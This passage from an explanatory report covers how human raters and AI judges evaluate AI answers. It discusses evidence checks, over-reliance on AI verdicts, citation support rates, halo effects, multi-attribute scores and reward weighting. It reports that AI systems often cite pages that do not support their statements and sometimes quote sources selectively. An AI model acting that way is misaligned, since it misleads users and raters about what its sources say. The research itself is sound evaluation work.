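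A reference can still help when the model can answer questions that the rater can't, as long as someone else knows the answer. A specialist can write it once, and many less knowledgeable raters can use it. But if developers have another model write the reference, an error that both models make will look correct because the answer matches the reference. For a question that no one has settled, raters have to look for evidence that supports or contradicts the answer's individual claims.

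## Having raters check evidence before they approve

A developer can require raters who have no reference answer to read outside evidence for a statement before they approve it, so that a confident tone is not enough. The evidence can come from a new search or from the sources that the answer cites. Searching tests whether the statement is true, whereas reading a cited source mainly tests whether the model reported that source correctly.

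Searching for evidence takes time, so developers may have an AI assistant collect it. Raters may then over-rely on the assistant, following it when it is wrong and they would have done better alone.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in experiments at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers recruited raters for the experiments through the website Prolific, without selecting them for fact-checking skill. These raters could search the web and were told to call a sentence accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

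The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence for and against each one, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained how they bore on each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. It checked every sentence 50 times. The most common verdict became its rating, and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 18 of 30 valid runs called a sentence accurate, the AI would rate it accurate with 60% confidence.

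Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. Majority votes of several raters were more accurate than individuals but less accurate than the AI. Raters could still help, because the AI made many of its mistakes on sentences where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority verdict for the rest. This raised accuracy across all sentences to 89.3%. The improvement is small because raters decided only 15% of the cases. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it decided, so even perfect raters could have raised the total only to about 93.5%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so it may do slightly worse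 on new ones.

### Which parts of the AI's work to show

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the assistant could help people with the hard sentences. The assistant was wrong about two in five of these sentences, so its verdicts could mislead raters, but the web pages it had found might still be useful. The researchers compared ten displays to see which parts of its work to show. One gave no help. Eight showed different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The tenth showed two AI write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. A separate group of about 72 people used each display.

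| Display | Accuracy on hard sentences | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other published figures. The paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in one caption and 67.3% in its statistical appendix, but 67.3% fits the other two figures in that row.

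Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters more accurate where the AI was right, but less accurate than chance where it was wrong. Raters over-relied on the AI even though every assisted display carried a warning that the information could be misleading. They also over-relied on it when the display added the AI's confidence, or showed only its verdict and confidence. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting 80% of their verdicts right, but where the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters.

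Search results with quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did not measurably harm them when it was wrong. One likely reason is that raters had to draw the conclusion themselves. Another is that the AI sometimes found good evidence but misread it, and raters could still read it correctly. Search results without selected quotations hardly helped (68.7%), so selecting the relevant passages seems to have mattered. The two opposing write-ups did not help either (64.9%), perhaps because they gave raters twice as much text as any other display.

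The evidence that verdicts with reasoning do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The benefit of quotations has a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted one. If none of the nine had any effect, at least one would still produce a result this strong about one time in five. The quotations display was also not significantly better than most of the other assisted displays. Jain and colleagues report accuracy without separate approval rates for accurate and inaccurate sentences, so readers cannot calculate d', and some of the improvement could come from raters becoming more or less strict.

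### What practice changed

To collect enough ratings for majority votes, Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with quotations and opened it to everyone in their pool, including previous participants. The majority was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. Combining the majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences raised total accuracy to 91.3%, the best result in the series.

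The two-point improvement over the original 89.3% reflects both the quotations and the raters' practice. In a later round, individual raters without assistance were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. When the hard sentences were routed to these experienced raters, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations. Half or more of the improvement may therefore have come from the raters' experience.

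The quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters, and the fullest display, which showed the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% without assistance to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, which some raters had also gained on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Weaker raters may also have dropped out between rounds. Either way, a display that helps new raters may not help the same workforce a few months later, so developers would need to keep testing it.

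The assistant used a model that is now old. With a better one, there could be fewer sentences on which people do better than the AI. Routing depends on finding those sentences, which requires an AI whose confidence matches its accuracy and raters who do not simply repeat its mistakes.

### Reading passages or reading an explanation

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a different AI model and claims designed to be difficult. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles in order to fool readers. Sixteen participants saw only the claims. The other four groups of 16 saw one of the following:

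- ten passages from Wikipedia
- a short explanation by ChatGPT, based on those passages, of whether the claim was true
- two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it
- both the passages and the single explanation

| What participants saw | Overall accuracy | Where ChatGPT's single explanation was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
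| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the other columns, using the 78% of claims on which ChatGPT was right.

People who read the explanation were about as accurate as those who read the passages, and took an average of 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But they tended to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. They would have scored higher, at 78%, if they had agreed with every explanation. A developer would therefore have gained nothing by paying these raters, since ChatGPT's own verdicts cost less.

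Adding the passages to the explanation did not reliably fix this. Participants took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but they were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. The groups were small, and Si and colleagues found no significant difference from showing either the explanation or the passages alone. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect raters to correct an AI's verdict just because the sources appear next to it.

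The two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance but made people less accurate where the single explanation would have been right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT's supporting explanation repeated that ranking, its opposing explanation put him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Participants could not tell which was correct without seeing the source. Of the reasons participants gave for their verdicts, 41.8% were that one side was more convincing. Two-sided explanations can therefore lead raters back to judging persuasiveness, which the evidence check was supposed to prevent.

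Passages help only if they contain the relevant facts. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten passages lacked at least one sentence needed for the verdict, and participants did worse on these claims. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant found only a couple of tours in the passages but judged the claim true anyway. A strict evidence rule would have required the participant to withhold approval.

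### Opening every cited source

Many AI systems now cite web pages, so a developer can also have raters open each cited page and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, developed a procedure for this and used it on four search chatbots (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). Before they began, the 34 raters read guidelines, judged five practice answers and received personal feedback.

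Raters first scored how fluent and how useful the answer seemed. They then removed sentences that made no statement about the outside world, such as a question to the user. For each remaining sentence, they decided whether a reader would agree that it was true "according to" the cited pages. Finally, they judged whether each citation gave full support, partial support or none. Rating an answer with citations took about four minutes.

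Two scores summarise the verdicts. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. A citation that supports only part of its sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. The second cites a page that fully supports it, the third cites an irrelevant page, and the fourth cites nothing. Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count as supporting, so precision is 75%.

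The real averages were almost the same, at 51.5% for recall and 74.5% for precision. Yet the same raters had given the answers an average of 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness, so their first impressions were evidently a poor guide to whether the sources supported the text. When three raters judged the same answers, pairs of them agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of verdict, so ordinary crowdworkers can apply the procedure fairly consistently after some training.

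In a comparison of only four systems, Bing Chat had the highest citation precision (89.5%) but the lowest usefulness score (4.34), while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest usefulness score (4.62). Liu and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. Bing Chat often copied sentences from its sources, so its statements were easy to verify even when they did not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which a rater who checked only citations would have approved.

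### Newer figures and what counts as support

Newer systems still cite pages that do not support what they write. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used an AI judge to check the citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attributed to them. A rater who opened a link, saw the right topic and moved on would approve many unsupported statements.

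When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. In this experiment, a long list of sources was a sign that more of the citations needed checking, even though such a list can make a report look thorough.

Other tests give quite different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which research systems got 78% to 94% of their citations right and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Some of this variation comes from differences in the questions and models, and some from where the judge draws the line between partial and full support.

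People and AI judges can disagree widely about whether evidence supports a claim. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two human annotators checked 100 cited claims. One found support for 78 and the other for 82, while the first version of the study's AI judge found support for only 32. Giving partial support its own score is one way to reduce such disagreement. In a competition described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), human or AI assessors gave a sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

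AI judges could also reduce raters' work by choosing which sources they should open. *GANDR* (2026) tested a citation checker for legal answers against two annotators with legal training, who could not see its verdicts. The checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators questioned, and they agreed with about 80% of its flags. A rater who opened only the flagged sources would miss about one problem in eight. The share missed may be higher, because the annotators judged a list of claims prepared by the system and could not notice any it had left out.

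### GopherCite and its two verdicts

Raters need less time to check a citation if they can see the relevant passage instead of an entire web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in GopherCite, a DeepMind question-answering model that gives a short answer and one quotation from a page it found through Google. The software forces the quotation to match the page word for word, so the model cannot invent it.

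Raters made two yes-or-no judgments about each answer. An answer was "plausible" if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It was "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed more information or knew that the answer was false. They also chose the better of two answers. The researchers collected training data only from raters whose choices had matched the researchers' own at least 85% of the time.

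Two of the published examples show why raters need to judge plausibility and support separately, since a single overall score would have hidden the difference between the two failures. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds there, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, because it does not explain anything. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in a rugby poem, GopherCite gave an exact date in 1977 and quoted a verse that contains no date. Raters marked that answer as plausible but not supported.

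The best versions of GopherCite gave plausible, supported answers to 80% of the factual questions and 67% of those that asked for an explanation. The researchers tested them on filtered sets of about 120 questions of each type. Menick and colleagues report that even with quotations on screen, raters often based their preferences on how an answer was structured, especially when both answers gave similar information. An evidence check can protect the verdict on support from the influence of presentation without protecting a general preference that the developer collects on the same screen.

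### Why a supported answer can still be false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false but common answers. Raters marked 59.3% of its answers as both plausible and supported. In a separate test, raters judged the same answers without the quotations but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, and found only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

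Some of the difference comes from sources that are not meant literally. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters accepted the quote as support, though their comments suggest they knew the answer was not literally true. The format also encouraged the mistake, because the model must quote a source and it is hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

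A quotation can also be genuine but selective. One GopherCite answer says cooking food in a microwave might promote nutrient retention, but it omits the source page's qualification that this may happen "in some cases". Raters still marked the answer as supported. The full quotation was on screen, so a careful rater could have noticed the omission. It is harder to notice evidence the model did not quote at all, such as later studies that failed to repeat a result.

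The earlier answer about ibuprofen and warfarin would have the same problem, because it could cite a reliable page for each fact and pass every check. A rater could find the danger by searching for the two drugs together, but the citation rule does not require that search.

Large studies confirm that an answer can have well-supported statements and still be poor. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected the AI Overviews that Google displayed for more than 3,000 health questions. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. An AI judge also graded the answers against criteria written by physicians. Answers with better-supported statements were no more accurate, though errors by the automatic graders could have hidden a weak relationship. The answers also earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness, and checking existing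 citations cannot reveal what an answer leaves out.

The source may also be a poor one. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to examine 761,495 citations from ten models. The judge found that 30.6% misrepresented the cited page and 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the question, such as a personal blog cited for medical advice. The two faults varied separately across models. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% were unsuitable. For GPT-5, the figures were 42.3% and 8.0%. A rater who checked only whether sources supported the claims would prefer the Claude Haiku model, even though it used unsuitable sources more often.

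Raters therefore also need to ask, at a minimum, whether the source is a good one for this subject and whether other evidence contradicts it. Menick and colleagues suggest having another AI system look for quotations against the answer. Experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Si and colleagues give a reason to show raters those quotations without persuasive arguments around them. The assistant at Google DeepMind already searched for evidence on both sides, but no display tested there showed only opposing quotations.

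### AI judges that look things up

AI judges can run searches and tests themselves. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a system that first decides whether to check a pair of answers for factual accuracy, run their code or check their calculations. For factual answers, it searches the web for support for each individual claim. A language model then reads the findings and chooses the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary AI judge.

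To test the checking tools on long factual answers, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 100 questions and planted one to three factual errors in one of them. A simple AI judge chose the answer without planted errors in 63% of pairs, and checking with web searches raised this to 81%. A judge with more detailed instructions, which had to write its own answer first, did nearly as well without the tools (78%) and improved to only 80% with them.

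Three non-expert human annotators declared a tie in 18% of cases on average. When they did choose, they were right 76.8% of the time. If each tie counts as half correct, their accuracy was about 72%. This puts the AI judges with tools ahead of people, as in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, but 100 pairs are too few to measure the difference precisely. The annotators also did not see the AI's search findings, so the study cannot show how much those findings would have helped them. And because the same model wrote both answers in a similar style, the test provides little evidence about how well judges resist being swayed by polished writing.

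The programming test comes closer to that problem. Each of 310 pairs contained a correct program from the APPS collection and a faulty one by GPT-4. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance, choosing the correct program in 26% to 42% of pairs, perhaps because they preferred code in the style of their own model family. The judge with detailed instructions improved from 38% to 72% when it could run the code. Because every faulty program came from GPT-4, the researchers cannot tell which feature attracted the judges, but running the programs largely overcame their preference for the faulty ones.

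On difficult arithmetic problems, the judge with detailed instructions did better without the tools, though they helped on another set of mathematics problems. In 9 of 30 failures that Findeis and colleagues examined, the system had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a request that the better reply had rightly refused. When the researchers gave GPT-4o web search and a way to run code but left out the step-by-step procedure, its accuracy did not improve noticeably on any of the four datasets they tried.

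## Scoring correctness, helpfulness and style separately

Raters in the GopherCite study judged separately whether an answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. Developers can extend this idea by asking for separate scores for correctness, helpfulness and style. A well-written wrong answer should then score high on style and low on correctness. This only works if raters judge each quality separately, because three scores based on the same overall impression give the developer no more information than one.

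### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that people's ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together, even when the qualities have little to do with each other. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives his figures for one person who rated 137 aviation cadets. The rater's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Intelligent cadets may well make better leaders, but there is no obvious reason why they should have much better physiques. The rater probably let a general opinion of each cadet influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect.

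Some correlation between scores is legitimate. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, distinguish illusory halo, which comes from the rater's bias, from true halo, which comes from real overlap between the qualities. The two are hard to separate because both make the scores more similar. Halo also varies in strength. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) brings together human ratings of computer-generated text in which many criteria correlated only weakly. For image captions, the correlation between thoroughness and correctness was 0.41.

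Giving raters a separate box for each kind of error does not stop style from affecting how they judge correctness. Crowdworkers in an experiment by Hosking and colleagues had such boxes and still marked fewer factual errors when an answer sounded assertive.

### Deliberately flawed answers

In *Style Over Substance* (2023; final version 2025), Wu and Aji tested separate scores on answers with known faults. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Six versions were about 100 words long: one correct, one with a minor factual error, one with several minor errors, one with several serious errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The other six had the same features at half the length. The researchers checked every answer and edited those in which GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

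The serious errors were obvious. One answer to a question about dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute.

Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowdworkers and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom they call experts. They also used two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Everyone compared answers in pairs and could declare a tie. The researchers turned these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players start at 1000 and gain points by winning. The expected score of A against B, with a tie counting as half a win, is

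1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to an expected score of 64%.

In one round, the judges gave a single overall verdict. In another, they compared the answers separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language. The table compares the overall ratings with the accuracy ratings.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers: overall → accuracy | Experts: overall → accuracy | GPT-4: overall → accuracy |
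|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 → 1056 | 1162 → 1180 | 1482 → 1200 |
| Correct, half the length | 970 → 963 | 1029 → 1040 | 1096 → 1158 |
| Correct, bad grammar | 1015 → 1015 | 1108 → 1076 | 771 → 1018 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 → 1036 | 1024 → 1044 | 1206 → 993 |
| Several serious errors | 1025 → about 1030 | 892 → 963 | 861 → 794 |

(The approximate figure follows from the other 11 accuracy ratings, since all 12 must average 1000.)

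Wu and Aji conclude that factual errors lower an answer's rating less than brevity or bad grammar does. This is true of the crowdworkers, whose overall verdicts put answers with serious errors above short correct ones and slightly above ungrammatical ones. In those verdicts, a correct, full-length answer had an expected score of only 59% against one with serious errors. GPT-4 also rated answers with several minor errors above short ones, and answers with serious errors above ungrammatical ones. The experts did better, rating answers with serious errors well below both the short and the ungrammatical ones. Part of the penalty for brevity came from the instructions, which listed level of detail as a merit.

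Separate scores clearly helped GPT-4, which rated all three correct versions as more accurate than both of the versions with several errors. The crowdworkers' ratings hardly changed. None in the table moved by more than 35 points, and the crowdworkers still rated answers with serious errors as more accurate than a short correct answer. The experts did not clearly improve either, although their ratings are based on far fewer comparisons.

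GPT-4 still showed signs of a halo effect. It rated ungrammatical answers 182 points lower for accuracy than correct ones, though neither contained planted factual errors. It also rated answers with serious factual errors lower for language than correct ones (995 versus 1415), though they were meant to be equally fluent.

### Separate boxes or separate tasks

GPT-4 judged accuracy, helpfulness and language in three independent queries, so its verdict on one could not influence the next. The crowdworkers, however, answered all three questions on one screen. Their results show that asking separate questions on the same screen did not help, but they don't show whether separate tasks would have.

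*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) compared collecting scores in one task with collecting them in separate tasks. Crowdworkers rated 300 texts that three systems had generated from structured data. They scored naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written the text), informativeness (whether it included all the useful information) and overall quality. In the first setup, they gave all three scores together and could see the source data. In the second, they gave each score in a separate task, and the naturalness task did not show the source data.

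| Correlation with overall quality (six-point scale) | Single task | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Informativeness | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Overall quality scores followed how natural the text sounded in the single task, but followed its informativeness (how much of the information it contained) in separate tasks. Agreement between raters on overall quality also rose from 0.02 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. When raters used either of two other scales, the link between naturalness and quality also disappeared in separate tasks, but informativeness already correlated with quality in the single task (0.48 and 0.55). The complete reversal in the table may therefore be partly due to the six-point scale.

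*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a larger competition between text generators, whose organisers adopted the separate arrangement. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers found a similar result for essay marking in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*. Four groups of raters each scored a single trait of students' essays, while another group scored several traits. The study found evidence of illusory halo when one rater gave several scores. The researchers could also distinguish at most two underlying qualities in the trait scores, so a form with five or six boxes may collect less information than it seems to.

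Neither study checked the scores against gold labels, and scores can become less correlated without becoming more accurate, as happened with the rater training described in a later section. Separate tasks also do not make raters look up facts. The crowdworkers who accepted ten cups of coffee a day had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict, but they did not have to check anything. A correctness task probably needs one of the evidence checks described in the previous section.

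### Five scores for every answer

The chip maker NVIDIA collected separate scores on a larger scale. For the dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe, about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. They gave each answer a score from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- helpfulness: how well the answer gives users what they were looking for
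- correctness: whether it is true and covers everything the prompt asked for
- coherence: whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition
- complexity: how advanced its vocabulary is, from a child's to an expert's
- verbosity: how long it is compared with what the prompt calls for

Raters score complexity and verbosity to describe a response, so a high score isn't praise. In one example from the guidelines, the user asks for a yes or no on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for both helpfulness and correctness, while a full sentence that makes the same point gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness.

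For correctness, a 4 requires an answer with no errors and no missing details. A 3 allows small omissions but no misleading information, and a 2 means the answer is partly right and partly wrong. Annotators also recorded how confident they were in this score, and were to choose the lowest confidence level when they could not verify key information. They skipped prompts that required programming.

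At least three annotators scored every answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators scored the answer, and the researchers kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. They also clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators still disagreed on them. In all, the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations.

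| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer (2023) | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), used the same attributes for 37,000 answers. Wang and colleagues welcome the weaker link between verbosity and helpfulness, because a reward model trained on these scores is less likely to favour long answers. A correlation near zero could also occur if annotators preferred medium-length answers and marked down those that were too short or too long.

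### Halo or a real connection

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, so either score almost determines the other. Much of this correlation may reflect a real link, since a wrong answer seldom helps anyone. The definitions also overlap, because an answer cannot get full marks for correctness without doing what the prompt asked. Wang and colleagues add that nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, so an answer's helpfulness depended on its correctness.

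But the same annotators gave both scores, so a good first impression could have raised both. An annotator who missed a wrong date would also have scored the answer too high on both attributes, without any halo effect. The correlation alone cannot show how much each cause contributed.

Researchers could have different people rate correctness and helpfulness. If the correlation between the two scores fell sharply, the annotators' impressions or oversights probably produced much of the original correlation. It would fall somewhat anyway, because different people disagree by chance. A rough calculation from the kappa of 0.79 suggests that average scores from two separate groups of three annotators would correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the two qualities always went together. A result of 0.90 would therefore point to a real connection, but 0.60 would not.

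This test can miss the effect of polished writing, which could impress both groups. Researchers can address this by planting errors. They would take a correct answer, make a copy with a false statement in it, and prepare a polished and a clumsy version of each. The false statement should lower the correctness score, and clumsy writing should leave it unchanged. If the polished false version scores higher for correctness than the clumsy false one, presentation has influenced the score. If raters notice the false statement and lower the helpfulness score as well, that part of the correlation is real.

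Wu and Aji's experiment resembles this design, but GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so the ungrammatical answer about stress also gave different advice from the correct one. A stricter test would change only the grammar.

### Turning separate scores into one reward

A training algorithm needs a single number for each answer. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict all five attributes and then combined three of them:

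reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. In a weighted sum, a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. A gate prevents this by giving no credit for other attributes until correctness reaches a pass mark. In the version used below, an answer that fails gets only its correctness points (0.8 × correctness), and an answer that passes gets the full sum.

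Suppose a user asks how to stop a nosebleed. The usual advice is to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose for 10 to 15 minutes.

- Answer A is friendly and beautifully organised, but tells the user to tilt the head back.
- Answer B is clear and right, but does not mention how long to pinch.
- Answer C is right and complete, but so muddled that the user has to piece the steps together.

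| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Weighted sum | Gate, pass mark 3 | Gate, pass mark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | **6.0** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.7 | **5.7** | 2.4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | **5.4** |

The wrong advice scores highest under the weighted sum, but only because the rater gave A full marks for helpfulness despite the error. If the rater had lowered that score to 2, A's total would have been 4.7, the lowest of the three. A gate protects against a halo effect in the helpfulness score but not in the correctness score. If A's polish had earned it a 3 for correctness, it would have passed the lower mark and won with 6.8.

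A gate also increases the effect of small rating mistakes. If a rater wrongly gives B a 2 for correctness, B's weighted sum falls by 0.8, but its reward under the gate with a pass mark of 3 falls by 4.1. Developers therefore have most reason to use a gate when correctness verdicts are reliable, for example when they come from a reference answer or an evidence check.

Developers can also learn from data how to combine the scores. In *LLM-RUBRIC* by Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), an AI judge answers nine questions about a conversation in separate queries, and a small neural network uses the results to predict how satisfied a particular human judge would be. The network's typical error was below 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, about half that of the AI judge's own satisfaction score. But because the network is trained to predict satisfaction, it will learn to reward polish if polish makes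 people more satisfied with wrong answers.

NVIDIA's later results leave it unclear whether a reward model needs separate scores. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model did slightly better on RewardBench, by 93.0% to 92.4%, and needed no weights for combining scores. This result would be expected if helpfulness scores already contain nearly all the information in correctness scores. On the benchmark's hardest conversation category, which includes answers designed to mislead judges, the five-attribute model led by 85.5% to 84.2%. Both differences are small, and they concern how well reward models choose between answers, not how well people rate them.

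### Finer criteria and closer agreement

When raters or AI judges disagree about a score, developers may try to define the score more precisely. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five AI judges. They had a language model split each criterion into smaller ones and identified the ones the judges disagreed about most. The language model then rewrote those criteria more clearly, sometimes with examples. It had no access to human ratings.

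The researchers tried the method on news summaries that human experts had scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They used a rank correlation to measure agreement with the experts.

| Criteria given to the AI judges | Agreement with one another | Agreement with human experts |
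|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Split into smaller criteria | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Split, with disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Split, with other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria made the judges agree more with one another but no more with the experts. Han and Kim suggest that an unclear criterion has several possible readings, and that a language model cannot identify the one the experts meant without human ratings. Its rewrite may adopt a different reading, which all the judges then follow. Simply splitting the criteria improved neither kind of agreement. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and ordinary dialogue, the full method had no reliable effect on either.

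Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and a small number of human ratings to decide what those criteria should mean. Their experiment involved only AI judges, but human annotators can also agree on a wrong score. Suppose three of five HelpSteer2 annotators miss an invented statistic and score an answer 4 for helpfulness, while the two who notice it give a 1. HelpSteer2's rule keeps the three sets of scores that agree most, so it would discard the scores from the two annotators who noticed the error.

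## Comparing two answers or scoring one at a time

HelpSteer2's annotators used absolute scoring, rating each answer on a fixed scale. Chatbot Arena's users make pairwise comparisons, choosing the better of two answers. A reward model can learn from either kind of judgment, but style affects the two kinds differently.

### How style breaks a tie

Suppose a rater's impression of an answer equals its quality plus 0.3 points if the tone is assertive. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the answer with the better impression. In absolute scoring, the rater rounds each impression to a whole number from 1 to 7.

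| Quality of A and B | Assertive answer | Impressions of A and B | Pairwise choice | Scores of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 and 5.0 | A | 5.3 and 5.0 | A | 5 and 5 |
| 5.0 and 5.2 | A | 5.3 and 5.2 | A | 5 and 5 |
| 5.0 and 5.4 | neither | 5.0 and 5.4 | B | 5 and 5 |
| 5.3 and 5.3 | A | 5.6 and 5.3 | A | 6 and 5 |

When the answers are equally good and both score 5, only tone can decide the pairwise choice, while the scores correctly show a tie. But the same rounding also produces a tie when B is better and neither answer is assertive. In the last row, the bonus raises A's rounded score from 5 to 6, so absolute scoring also favours the assertive answer.

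On average, rounding leaves the bias in place. If impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, a bonus of 0.3 raises the score by a full point in 30% of cases, which averages 0.3 points. A reward model trained to predict the scores could still learn to favour assertive answers.

Forcing raters to choose between two answers with equally good content does little harm if their choices are random. When they choose each answer half the time, the Bradley-Terry model described earlier gives both the same strength. But if tone leads them to choose the assertive one 70% of the time, the model estimates a difference in strength of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, even though the content is equally good.

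### Flipping an AI judge's preference

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured this effect in four AI judges, two Llama and two Qwen models. They define a distractor as an appealing feature that is irrelevant to what the judge is supposed to assess. They tested assertiveness, wordiness and flattery.

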